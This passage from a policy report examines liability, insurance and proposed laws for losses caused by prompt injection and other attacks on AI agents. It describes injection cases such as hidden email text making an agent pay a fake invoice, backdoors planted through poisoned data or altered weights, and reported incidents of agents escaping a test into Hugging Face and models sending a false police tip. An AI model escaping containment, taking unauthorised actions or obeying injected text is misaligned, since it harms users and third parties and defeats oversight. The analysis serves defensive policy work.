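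| Hidden text makes an agent leak tenants' records | Privacy | No, but data protection law may help |
| A fake invoice fools the property company's agent | £900 | No |

The directive therefore does little about the most common targets of prompt injection. Where it does apply, developers face much stricter liability than under their contracts. A manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. A product can be defective because of a security weakness, and the manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker. According to the preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A sentence in the manual about malicious instructions may satisfy the ETSI standard, but it won't be enough to avoid liability under the directive.

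A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence doesn't fit prompt injection, which is well known in the industry. The dispute will more likely be over what safety the public is entitled to expect. The maker of the home assistant could argue that nobody can expect immunity to prompt injection when no developer can provide it. The owner could answer that if strangers can fool an assistant, people are entitled to expect it to ask before deleting every photo. The owner's argument seems stronger, because the manufacturer chose the assistant's permissions and could have changed them.

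The company that supplied the model can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, unless it proves that the fault lay in how the assistant's maker designed the product. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company and leave the two companies to settle their shares. If the injured person carelessly ignored a security update that would have prevented the damage, a court can reduce the award.

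Victims would struggle to prove any of this without the developer's records, so courts can order disclosure once a claim is plausible. If a defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this.

Each member state has to write these rules into its own law by 9 December. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that in June ten had published drafts and only Hungary had adopted a law. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland hadn't published a draft by 4 December, although the government department responsible expected to meet the deadline. Individuals generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law implements it, so people in some countries may get the new rights late. In the UK, where the property company is, the Law Commission is only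 consulting on a similar change.

### AI as a product in US courts

In the United States, most product liability law comes from the states, and courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product. In the leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot over her son's suicide. The company argued that software can't be a product. On 21 May 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss her claim that the design was defective, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

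Lawyers disagree about how much the court decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims targeted specific design features. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, whether the chatbot was a product remained an open question. The ruling let a claim go forward, but the parties settled before the court reached the merits, so it never decided whether the chatbot was defective.

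Cases in California may provide a fuller answer. In February 2026 a court there coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI over psychological harm. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings. In the related field of social media, a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube on 9 June because there was substantial evidence that design features had harmed the plaintiff, regardless of the content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*.

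The distinction between design and content could help victims of attacks. Letting an agent change bank details without confirmation is a design choice, even if an attacker wrote the email that prompted the change. But claims over lost money may fail even if courts accept that AI systems are products. In December 2025 a federal court dismissed addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings, holding that New York product liability law requires physical injury. An American company that loses money through a hijacked agent would probably have to rely on its contract.

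### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

Legal economists, most famously Guido Calabresi, have suggested placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost, which gives that party a reason to prevent it. For example, suppose attackers have a 4% chance each year of hijacking a company's AI agent and causing a loss of £500,000. The expected loss is £20,000 a year (0.04 × 500,000).

| Precaution | Who acts | Yearly cost | Expected loss avoided | Net gain |
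|---|---|---|---|---|
| A filter that halves the chance | Customer | £12,000 | £10,000 | −£2,000 |
| Removing an access right, so that a successful attack costs £50,000 | Customer | £3,000 | £18,000 | £15,000 |
| A fix that halves the chance for 1,000 such customers | Developer | £2 million | £10 million | £8 million |
| The same fix, if all 1,000 have removed the right | Developer | £2 million | £1 million | −£1 million |

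The filter works but costs more than it saves, whereas removing the access right is worth the cost. If every customer removes the right, the developer's fix is no longer worth the money. Across all 1,000 customers, precautions and remaining losses would total £5 million a year if they all removed the right, £12 million with the fix alone and £6 million with both. On these figures the loss should stay with the customers, roughly as the developers' terms provide.

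This assumes that customers act. The developer's fix is worth £10,000 to each customer that has kept the right and £1,000 to each that has removed it, so the fix pays for itself once 112 of the 1,000 customers have kept the right. If only 24% of customers removed the right, the same share that had AI security practices in the DSIT survey, the fix would save £7.84 million.

The developer might also be able to remove the right more cheaply than its customers can. If shipping the agent with the right switched off cost the developer £100,000, this would avoid most of the £3 million that 1,000 customers would otherwise spend. Customers that need the right could switch it on, and some would be correct to do so, because each customer's £3,000 cost has to include the value of whatever the agent can no longer do. If a customer's staff had to spend £20,000 worth of time a year approving payments by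 hand, removing the right would cost more than it saved.

### Where the idea runs into trouble

The property company doesn't know that its chance of loss is 4%. If it guessed 0.5%, it would expect to save only £2,250 a year by removing the right, and would keep it. The developer knows more about how often attacks succeed, and the customer knows more about how much a successful attack would cost it, so neither can do the calculation alone. A rule that leaves losses with customers makes much more sense if developers have to tell them how often attacks succeed.

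Victims may also be outside the contract between the vendor and the company. If £450,000 of the £500,000 loss fell on tenants and contractors, the company's own expected loss would be £2,000 a year, and removing the right would save it only £1,800. It would then keep a dangerous right that costs other people far more than £3,000. The vendor and the company can't be relied on to correct this in their contract, because neither bears the outsiders' losses. Legal liability to outsiders can correct it, but under current law many outsiders have no good claim for lost money.

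Making the developer pay for everything has the opposite problem, since customers would have no reason to give up convenient permissions. The developer would also pass on the cost, about £12,000 per customer with the fix in place, even to a careful customer that could have cut its risk to £2,000 by spending £3,000. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, makes the related point that by raising the cost of insurance, strict liability for enterprises could harm the people it is meant to protect.

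It seems better to divide the loss according to what each party controls. The developer would pay for losses caused by unsafe defaults, by hiding how likely attacks are to succeed, or by failing to make fixes that are worth their cost. The customer would pay for losses caused by access it gave the system despite knowing the risk. Even if both took reasonable precautions, some attacks would still cause losses that neither could have avoided cheaply, and insurance is meant to cover losses of that kind.

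### How insurers treat AI losses in 2026

Insurers are responding to AI in opposite ways. Since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add standard wording to general liability policies that excludes injury and property damage arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Some want to exclude AI from directors' and professional liability policies too. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* explains that leading cyber insurers have added wording that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure. But the limit for AI claims may be much lower, so a company with $5 million of cover might have only $500,000 for such a claim.

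*RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) summarises a study, published in September, in which researchers at the think tank RAND read insurers' regulatory filings. They found that some insurers exclude AI losses and inferred by elimination that most policies don't mention them. A customer with such a policy may not learn whether it is covered until it makes a claim.

Most cyber insurance policies require a specific security event, such as unauthorised access, and attacks on AI don't clearly meet that requirement. In April 2026 a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted its production databases in nine seconds, using a key with too many permissions. Nobody had attacked the company, so the deletion might not count as a security event. A prompt injection involves an attacker, which should make a claim easier, but the insurer could still dispute whether anyone had gained unauthorised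 access. Whoever sent the fake invoice only wrote to a public email address, and the agent paid using access that the property company had given it. If the policy covers fraud only when someone deceives an employee, the insurer could also object that the agent is not an employee.

One flaw can also affect many customers at once. If 1,000 customers each had an independent 4% chance of losing £500,000 in any year, their insurer would expect about 40 claims a year, or £20 million, and would rarely get more than 60, or £30 million. If one attack instead succeeded against all of them once every 25 years on average, the expected yearly cost would be the same, but the insurer would owe £500 million in the year it happened. Some insurers therefore exclude events in which one AI failure hits many customers. An executive at the insurance broker Aon has said the industry could absorb one $400 million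 loss but not 10,000 claims from one provider's error.

Analysts disagree about whether insurers are abandoning AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers are regulating AI by withdrawing cover, since many businesses effectively can't do what they can't insure. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think the fears are exaggerated. They point out that existing liability policies cover AI without mentioning it, and expect policies that cover it explicitly to grow as cyber insurance did.

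The RAND findings give Abraham and Sharkey some support, but an insurer can add an exclusion at the next renewal. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally said that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding coverage for it. Her company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, so she benefits if they worry about it.

Insurers could also use their prices to help customers judge risk. If an insurer charged the company in the example about £20,000 a year with the access right and £2,000 without it, the company could see how much the right adds to its risk, which it can't work out on its own. But insurers have few past claims on which to base such prices, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. In the meantime, the property company should ask its insurer in writing, before it renews, whether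 the policy pays when hidden text in an email makes the agent send money, and up to what limit.

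## Proposed policy measures compared

Lawsuits and insurance mostly deal with attacks that have already succeeded. Since 2019, researchers, campaigners, companies and legislators have proposed ways to prevent attacks, from voluntary checklists to a licence for every advanced model. The earlier proposals were about attacks on AI systems. The main bills before the US Congress in December 2026 are mostly about disasters that AI systems might cause, and only parts of them deal with attacks on those systems.

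### Comiter's compliance programmes

Comiter (2019), a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed one of the first complete policy schemes in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*. The paper opens with a hypothetical terrorist who puts $1.50 worth of tape on stop signs so that self-driving cars see green lights. Comiter thought the weakness was inherent in how the algorithms learn, and that governments therefore couldn't wait for a technical fix or rely on their existing cybersecurity policies alone.

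He proposed "AI security compliance" programmes, modelled on PCI, the security standard for businesses that handle card payments. The regulator for each industry would run its own programme, which would cover three stages:

- Before adopting a system, an organisation would do a suitability test. It would weigh how easily someone could attack the system, how much damage an attack could do, and whether there was a way to do the job without AI.
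- While building and running the system, it would change its IT to make attacks harder to carry out.
- It would write a plan in advance for responding to an attack.

Comiter's proposed programmes would be compulsory for government uses of AI, for companies that sell AI to governments, and for private uses where an attack would have severe consequences for society. They would be optional elsewhere, so as not to slow innovation. He wanted to start with five areas: content filters, the military, law enforcement, commercial tasks that AI was taking over from people, and civil society.

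Much of this has since become standard advice. The NCSC and its partner agencies now recommend something close to the suitability test before anyone deploys an agent, and every official guide recommends a response plan. But the advice is voluntary, and the DSIT survey suggests that most businesses don't follow it.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are the closest equivalent to Comiter's compulsory tier. The Act covers law enforcement and hiring but leaves out military systems and ordinary content filters, both of which he listed. His idea of using government purchasing has made less progress, since NIST hasn't finished the control overlays that would give US agencies something specific to ask for.

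His choice of areas was partly right. Attackers did target spam filters. They also targeted identity checks, which AI was taking over from clerks, for money. The terrorist attack using tape that he described has not happened.

### What the Georgetown-Stanford workshop recommended

In July 2022, CSET and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center brought together security specialists, researchers, lawyers and officials to discuss weaknesses in AI. The resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn et al., 2023), is more cautious than Comiter's. Most of the attacks studied had taken place in laboratories, and nobody had a good picture of the weaknesses in deployed systems. Partly for that reason, the participants mostly avoided proposing sweeping legal changes. They did agree that attacks would become more common and that work should start straight away.

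Comiter thought the existing tools inadequate, but the workshop wanted to see how far they could be used. Most of its recommendations concern processes and attitudes inside organisations, such as sharing information about attacks and considering security at every stage of a system's life, and four are addressed to governments.

**Clarify existing powers.** US agencies with authority over cyber security should explain how their rules apply to AI, as the FDA did in its 2025 draft guidance on medical devices. The International Center for Law & Economics has since made a good case to NIST for more such explanations. Privacy and communications laws rarely forbid companies from monitoring AI agents, but companies can't predict how the law will classify their logs, so they spend too little on logging, especially if they are small. Official explanations would cost very little, but they wouldn't help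 much in industries without a security regulator, such as property management.

The participants saw no need at that time to **amend anti-hacking law** to cover attacks on AI. Musser and colleagues point out elsewhere in the report that people often disagree about what counts as an attack. Wearing sunglasses to confuse face recognition is normal, and possibly admirable. Comiter had made a similar point about people who fool the surveillance systems of authoritarian governments. A law against evasion would have to distinguish these people from fraudsters in masks, whom prosecutors can already charge with fraud.

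The workshop met shortly before prompt injection got its name. That attack raises a new difficulty, because an attacker can publish hostile text on their own website without entering anybody's computer. The recommendation still seems right, though. Using hidden text to steal money is theft, and few people would want to prosecute a job applicant for putting white text in a CV.

Public programmes that fund AI research should give more weight to security, for instance by paying for open-source tools that help developers build more secure systems.

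Governments should pay for testing as well as standards, by providing test beds (shared facilities for trying out attacks) or making audits possible. A standard can require a system to withstand attacks, but a company with 100 staff can't check whether its system does.

This last idea has reached Congress in the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would have NIST and the Energy Department create test beds for AI security and organise a public hackathon. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office, the federal AI centre's work would include adversarial robustness, supply chain threats and model tampering, and it would receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

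That is the clearest reference to attacks on AI in any of the current federal proposals described here, and it has attracted little attention. The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills. The bills cleared committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### A bill of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product, so that when someone finds a flaw in one of them, users can check whether they are affected. A version for AI would add the models in the product and the data used to train them. Dempsey and Grotto suggested part of this in 2021, when they asked for component lists to include ready-made models.

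If a researcher discovers a backdoor in a model on a popular download site, the property company could use a bill of materials to find out in minutes whether its inbox agent uses that model. Otherwise it has to ask the vendor, who may have to ask a supplier. Buyers could also use it to see which classifier a security product contains.

A bill of materials works less well for training data. An entry such as "public web pages collected in 2025" wouldn't show whether anyone had planted a few hundred harmful documents among the pages, which can be enough to create a backdoor. A useful entry would need the address and date of every page, and developers would resist publishing that for commercial reasons. A bill of materials also doesn't prevent prompt injection.

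### Compulsory incident reports

The EU already requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would give companies 15 days to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. Companies would also have to maintain the ability to shut their systems down, and the department could order a shutdown.

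According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. It excludes incidents during structured testing, so it probably would not cover the event that prompted the bill, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

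Parnes gives some evidence that voluntary reporting misses many cases. Between July and October 2026, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions, but his own count is over 80. He also reports that Anthropic took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents had breached a system there.

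No attacker was behind these cases, but a successful prompt injection would be at least as easy to miss. A reporting deadline would probably have shortened OpenAI's delay more than Anthropic's, because such deadlines usually start when the company learns of the incident. A company that doesn't monitor its systems can therefore overlook an incident for months without missing the deadline.

### Liability, in both directions

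Some reformers want developers to pay for more of the harm their systems cause, and one of the bills in Congress would require this. The White House is leaning towards less liability, at least for companies that are victims of cyber attacks. As Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, the administration's AI task force has encouraged regulators not to take action against companies whose defences were overwhelmed by AI-fueled attacks. It reasons that precautions that were reasonable a short time ago may no longer be enough.

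Leniency seems fair to a hospital that attackers broke into with a method nobody had seen before. It would be much less fair to the hospital's patients if the same leniency covered an AI assistant that the hospital had given access to every record. If losses should fall on whoever could have avoided them at the lowest cost, relief ought to depend on what the company could have done, and removing an access right often costs little.

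Drafters of stricter liability rules also have to work out the details. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a blueprint that would hold developers liable for severe harm, with no blanket exemption. The institute thinks liability would give the blueprint's other duties consequences, but the blueprint states it only as a principle, and someone still has to turn that into a standard a court can apply.

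### The case for ordinary precautions

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, thinks lawmakers should start from existing security practices. In its framework of November 2026, McKinney and Python (2026), *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, it blames the summer's incidents on the companies' carelessness. The companies tested powerful agents on systems connected to the internet without basic precautions, and monitored them so poorly that they discovered most of the breaches long afterwards. Common-sense security would probably have prevented the incidents.

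Two months earlier, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, had named stronger sandboxing and monitoring as the missing precautions. They wanted new laws to address risks shown in those incidents and to close gaps in existing law so that AI companies can't take unreasonable risks with the public's security.

EFF discusses agents that went wrong without being attacked, but its approach also applies well to attacks. A sandbox contains an agent whether it has misunderstood its task or is following instructions in a stranger's email. Inspectors also know how to check for a sandbox, and they can do so without measuring how robust the model is.

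This is compatible with Comiter's view that existing methods couldn't solve the problem, because the two address different parts of it. Isolation would have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face, but it can't stop an altered stop sign from fooling a vision system or white text from changing a ranking. Where the harm comes from the model's judgement, somebody has to improve the model or stop relying on it.

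EFF's approach also leaves open what would motivate companies to take these precautions. They are decades old, yet some of the richest companies in the world didn't take them. Better advice wouldn't have changed that, so the changes to the law are the most important part of EFF's programme.

OpenAI, which was on the other side of the incident, has reached a similar position. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it asks governments to require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. This would suit OpenAI, whose terms already make customers responsible for what their agents do. The principle is sensible but harder to apply, because a vendor and a customer usually both control what an agent can access.

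### The three main bills in Congress

By early December 2026, there were three competing proposals to regulate the most advanced ("frontier") models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a joint bill by Obernolte and Trahan, but Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. It is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service's *Sen. Schiff Introduces Major AI Safety Package* (2026) dates to 3 December, would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills leave testing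 to independent organisations.

The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government standards. The bill, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. They first published an outline on 19 November, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

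#### What they would do about attacks on AI

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) mentions attacks on AI in two places. Large developers would have to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. They would also have to report any unauthorised access to the weights, or their modification or theft, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), leaves "modification" out of the reporting rule. The omission matters because someone who alters a model's weights can plant a backdoor without stealing anything.

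The bill's definitions and reporting rules don't mention evasion, poisoned training data or prompt injection. Some attacks might still be covered, because "loss of control" of a model is a reportable incident and the bill doesn't define the term, so a lawyer could argue that it includes a hijacked agent. But most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

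The definition includes a cyber attack that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". If a criminal had hijacked the model with hidden instructions, its developer could argue that a human had intervened. The definition therefore covers a model that attacks a power grid on its own initiative more clearly than one that a criminal has hijacked to do so. The agencies' October guidance on agents has a similar gap.

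The framework and the yearly audit would apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. These thresholds exclude almost everyone else involved in protecting AI systems, including the makers of the recruitment assistant and the inbox agent, who fall far below them. If Trahan's revision keeps these clauses, it would make the models underneath such products harder to steal or tamper with, but it would not change the products themselves.

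Transformer's comparison describes no clause in the MONITOR or SAFE AI Acts that deals specifically with attacks on AI, but either act could still help. A regulator that decides which models may be sold could require them to resist hijacking, and government evaluators inside a company would be well placed to test whether they do.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, but much would depend on whose intention counts. If hidden text makes an agent attack another company's server, the attacker intended the attack but the developer and user did not. A court that considered only the developer's intention would hold the developer liable. The property company's £900 would be a harder case, because the company is the agent's user and may not be a third party.

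#### When any of this might happen

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if it passed in January 2027, they would not start until mid-2028. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately. Transformer considers the 18-month delay the bill's biggest problem.

All three bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest, but different parties will control the new Congress and the White House, so the law firm considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

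The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. California has recently passed laws that create a framework for independent verification and a register of AI auditors, and in November the state's advisers recommended compulsory baseline standards and testing throughout a model's life (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). The Stop Rogue AI Act, another federal bill, is aimed at organisations that use agents. It would have NIST write guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). Those guidelines might be more useful to the property company than all three of the larger bills.

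### The measures side by side

| Measure | Who must act | When | Who checks | What is known about its effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance programmes (2019) | Government users, their suppliers and high-risk private users | Before adoption, during use and after an attack | Each industry's regulator | Nobody has run one in this form |
| Workshop recommendations (2023) | Agencies, developers and deploying organisations | At any time, voluntarily | Nobody | The FDA has since clarified its rules; nobody has measured a fall in attacks |
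| AI bill of materials | Developers and vendors | At sale and after each change | Buyers or a regulator | Should speed up the search for a bad component; no protection against prompt injection |
| Compulsory incident reports | Developers and manufacturers | 24 hours to 15 days after discovery, depending on the rule | The authority that receives them | The EU's rule is less than three months old |
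| Established security practice (EFF, 2026) | AI companies | During testing and use | Enforcers of existing law, once legislators have closed its gaps | EFF thinks it would have prevented this year's breaches |
| Robustness test with a pass mark | Developers | Before release and after updates | Government or independent testers | Can expose a weak model but can't prove that a model is strong |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Operators of the largest systems | Rules due 90 days after enactment | Department of Homeland Security | Not law; limits damage after something goes wrong |
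| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Large frontier developers | Yearly audits; assessments at least every six months for the very largest | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Not law; its specific rules on attacks protect only model weights |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Before release | Independent verifiers, with a regulator's approval | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers of advanced models | Before internal use or release; mostly 18 months after enactment | Government evaluators inside companies | Not law; not yet introduced as a bill |

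### Can anyone measure robustness well enough to require it?

The widest disagreement is about the robustness test with a pass mark. If regulators could measure how well a system resists attack, they could ban those that resist it poorly. Much of the vagueness in existing rules, such as "withstand" in the ETSI standard and "appropriate" in the AI Act, exists because nobody knows what threshold to set.

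#### Why a pass mark could mislead

A legal test has to be predictable so that companies know what they must do, but attackers need not limit themselves to the attacks it covers. Nasr and colleagues showed that defences that do well on a standard test can do very badly against attacks designed to defeat them. Developers facing a compulsory test would train their models on it, and the models might then score very well without being much safer.

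The number also depends on what the testers choose to test. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better in a restricted coding environment than on a graphical interface, so a single certificate would have been wrong for one of the two. Musser and colleagues add that some organisations retrain their models constantly and others adapt a shared model on many devices. Attacks and protections may not carry over from one version to the next, and a regulator can't retest every version.

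Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom concludes that legislators shouldn't try to write perfect rules for a technology that is hard to measure and moves faster than the law. In an endorsement of the FRONTIER Act published by Capitol Releases, he argues for a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

The July text goes some way towards this. Organisations that want a licence to assess developers must propose their own benchmarks and explain how they will keep them up to date. They lose the licence if technology makes their methods obsolete, or if models they approved prove inadequately protected and they hadn't pointed out the problem. This is a clever way around the difficulty of writing a test into law. But the developer chooses and pays its verifier, and a verifier known for failing developers may get little work, despite the conflict-of-interest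 rules.

#### Why imperfect measurement may be enough

A regulator can tell that a model is much less robust than its rivals without measuring its robustness exactly. In the Gray Swan contest, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Over 1,000 attempts on each model, that is about five successes against 85, a gap too large for chance to reverse. Two models with true rates of 0.2% and 0.3% would fail about two and three times over the same number of attempts, which is too small a difference to show which is more robust. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, it would take around 40,000 independent attempts on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A rule could therefore set a low minimum that removes the worst products, but it couldn't rank the good ones.

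Failing a test is stronger evidence that a system is vulnerable than passing is evidence that it is safe. A compulsory test with a low minimum standard relies on failures, as long as nobody advertises a pass as proof of safety.

No safe is impossible to open, so testers rate safes by how many minutes they resist an expert with particular tools. An AI system could have a similar rating, for example that a team of five with a week's access to the product found no way to make it send money. The testers would have to be free to adapt their attacks, which avoids most of the problems with fixed tests. The rating would also need an expiry date, because attacks on AI improve much faster than safe-cracking tools.

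Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September that developers' voluntary promises reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. Their letter is about AI safety in general, but the point also applies to adversarial attacks, because the developers of most agents in the *AI Agent Index* had disclosed no internal safety results. Customers therefore can't currently tell which product is more resistant to attack.

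#### What earlier mandates suggest

Cyber security rules for other industries give some evidence against the claim that such rules drive businesses away. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber* says that companies didn't leave New York after its Department of Financial Services wrote rules for banks and insurers, and that some went further than the rules required. This is an opinion article with no figures on whether breaches fell, and it doesn't settle the dispute.

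Certification under PCI, the model for Comiter's programmes, did not prevent a large theft from the American retailer Target. Assessors certified that Target met the standard in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen the card numbers of about 40 million customers. The certificate may have been accurate when it was issued.

Both sets of rules mostly require things an inspector can see, such as multi-factor authentication or encrypted card data. Neither makes a bank prove that it can resist 99% of burglars. If regulators had waited until they could measure that, banks would have had no rules. But Target shows that compliance with visible rules may be weak evidence that a company can survive a determined attack.

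Legislators could apply the same approach to AI today. They could require that an agent ask a person before it changes bank details, that new access stay off until a customer turns it on, and that vendors keep logs an agent can't delete. They could also require developers to test against attackers who adapt, and to publish the attackers' success rate along with the number of attempts, the settings and the safeguards. Legislators wouldn't need to set a pass mark, and customers could use the published figures to decide how much access to give.

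#### Who would do the testing

The Institute for Security and Technology observes that a requirement to test before release would constrain developers only to the extent that the US government's AI centre has the staff and tools to keep up. Because there are roughly five frontier developers, the institute thinks government assessment could be quicker and more independent than a private assessment industry built from nothing. This argument favours the SAFE AI Act's approach over the other two bills, at least for models.

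However, attackers mostly target products, of which there are thousands. A government team could test every leading model and never examine the property company's inbox agent, whose permissions determine how much damage an attack could do. Private testers could cover more products, but small vendors would struggle to pay them. Comiter's compromise of compulsory checks for dangerous uses and optional ones for the rest still looks reasonable if the definition of "dangerous" takes account of what a system can access. An agent that can pay invoices for thousands of customers deserves more attention than one that summarises meetings.

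A pass mark stricter than a low minimum would be easier to defend if separate teams of attackers got similar results on the same model. Their results still differ widely. OpenAI's automated attacker beat GPT-5.1 in far more scenarios of the same contest than human attackers had.
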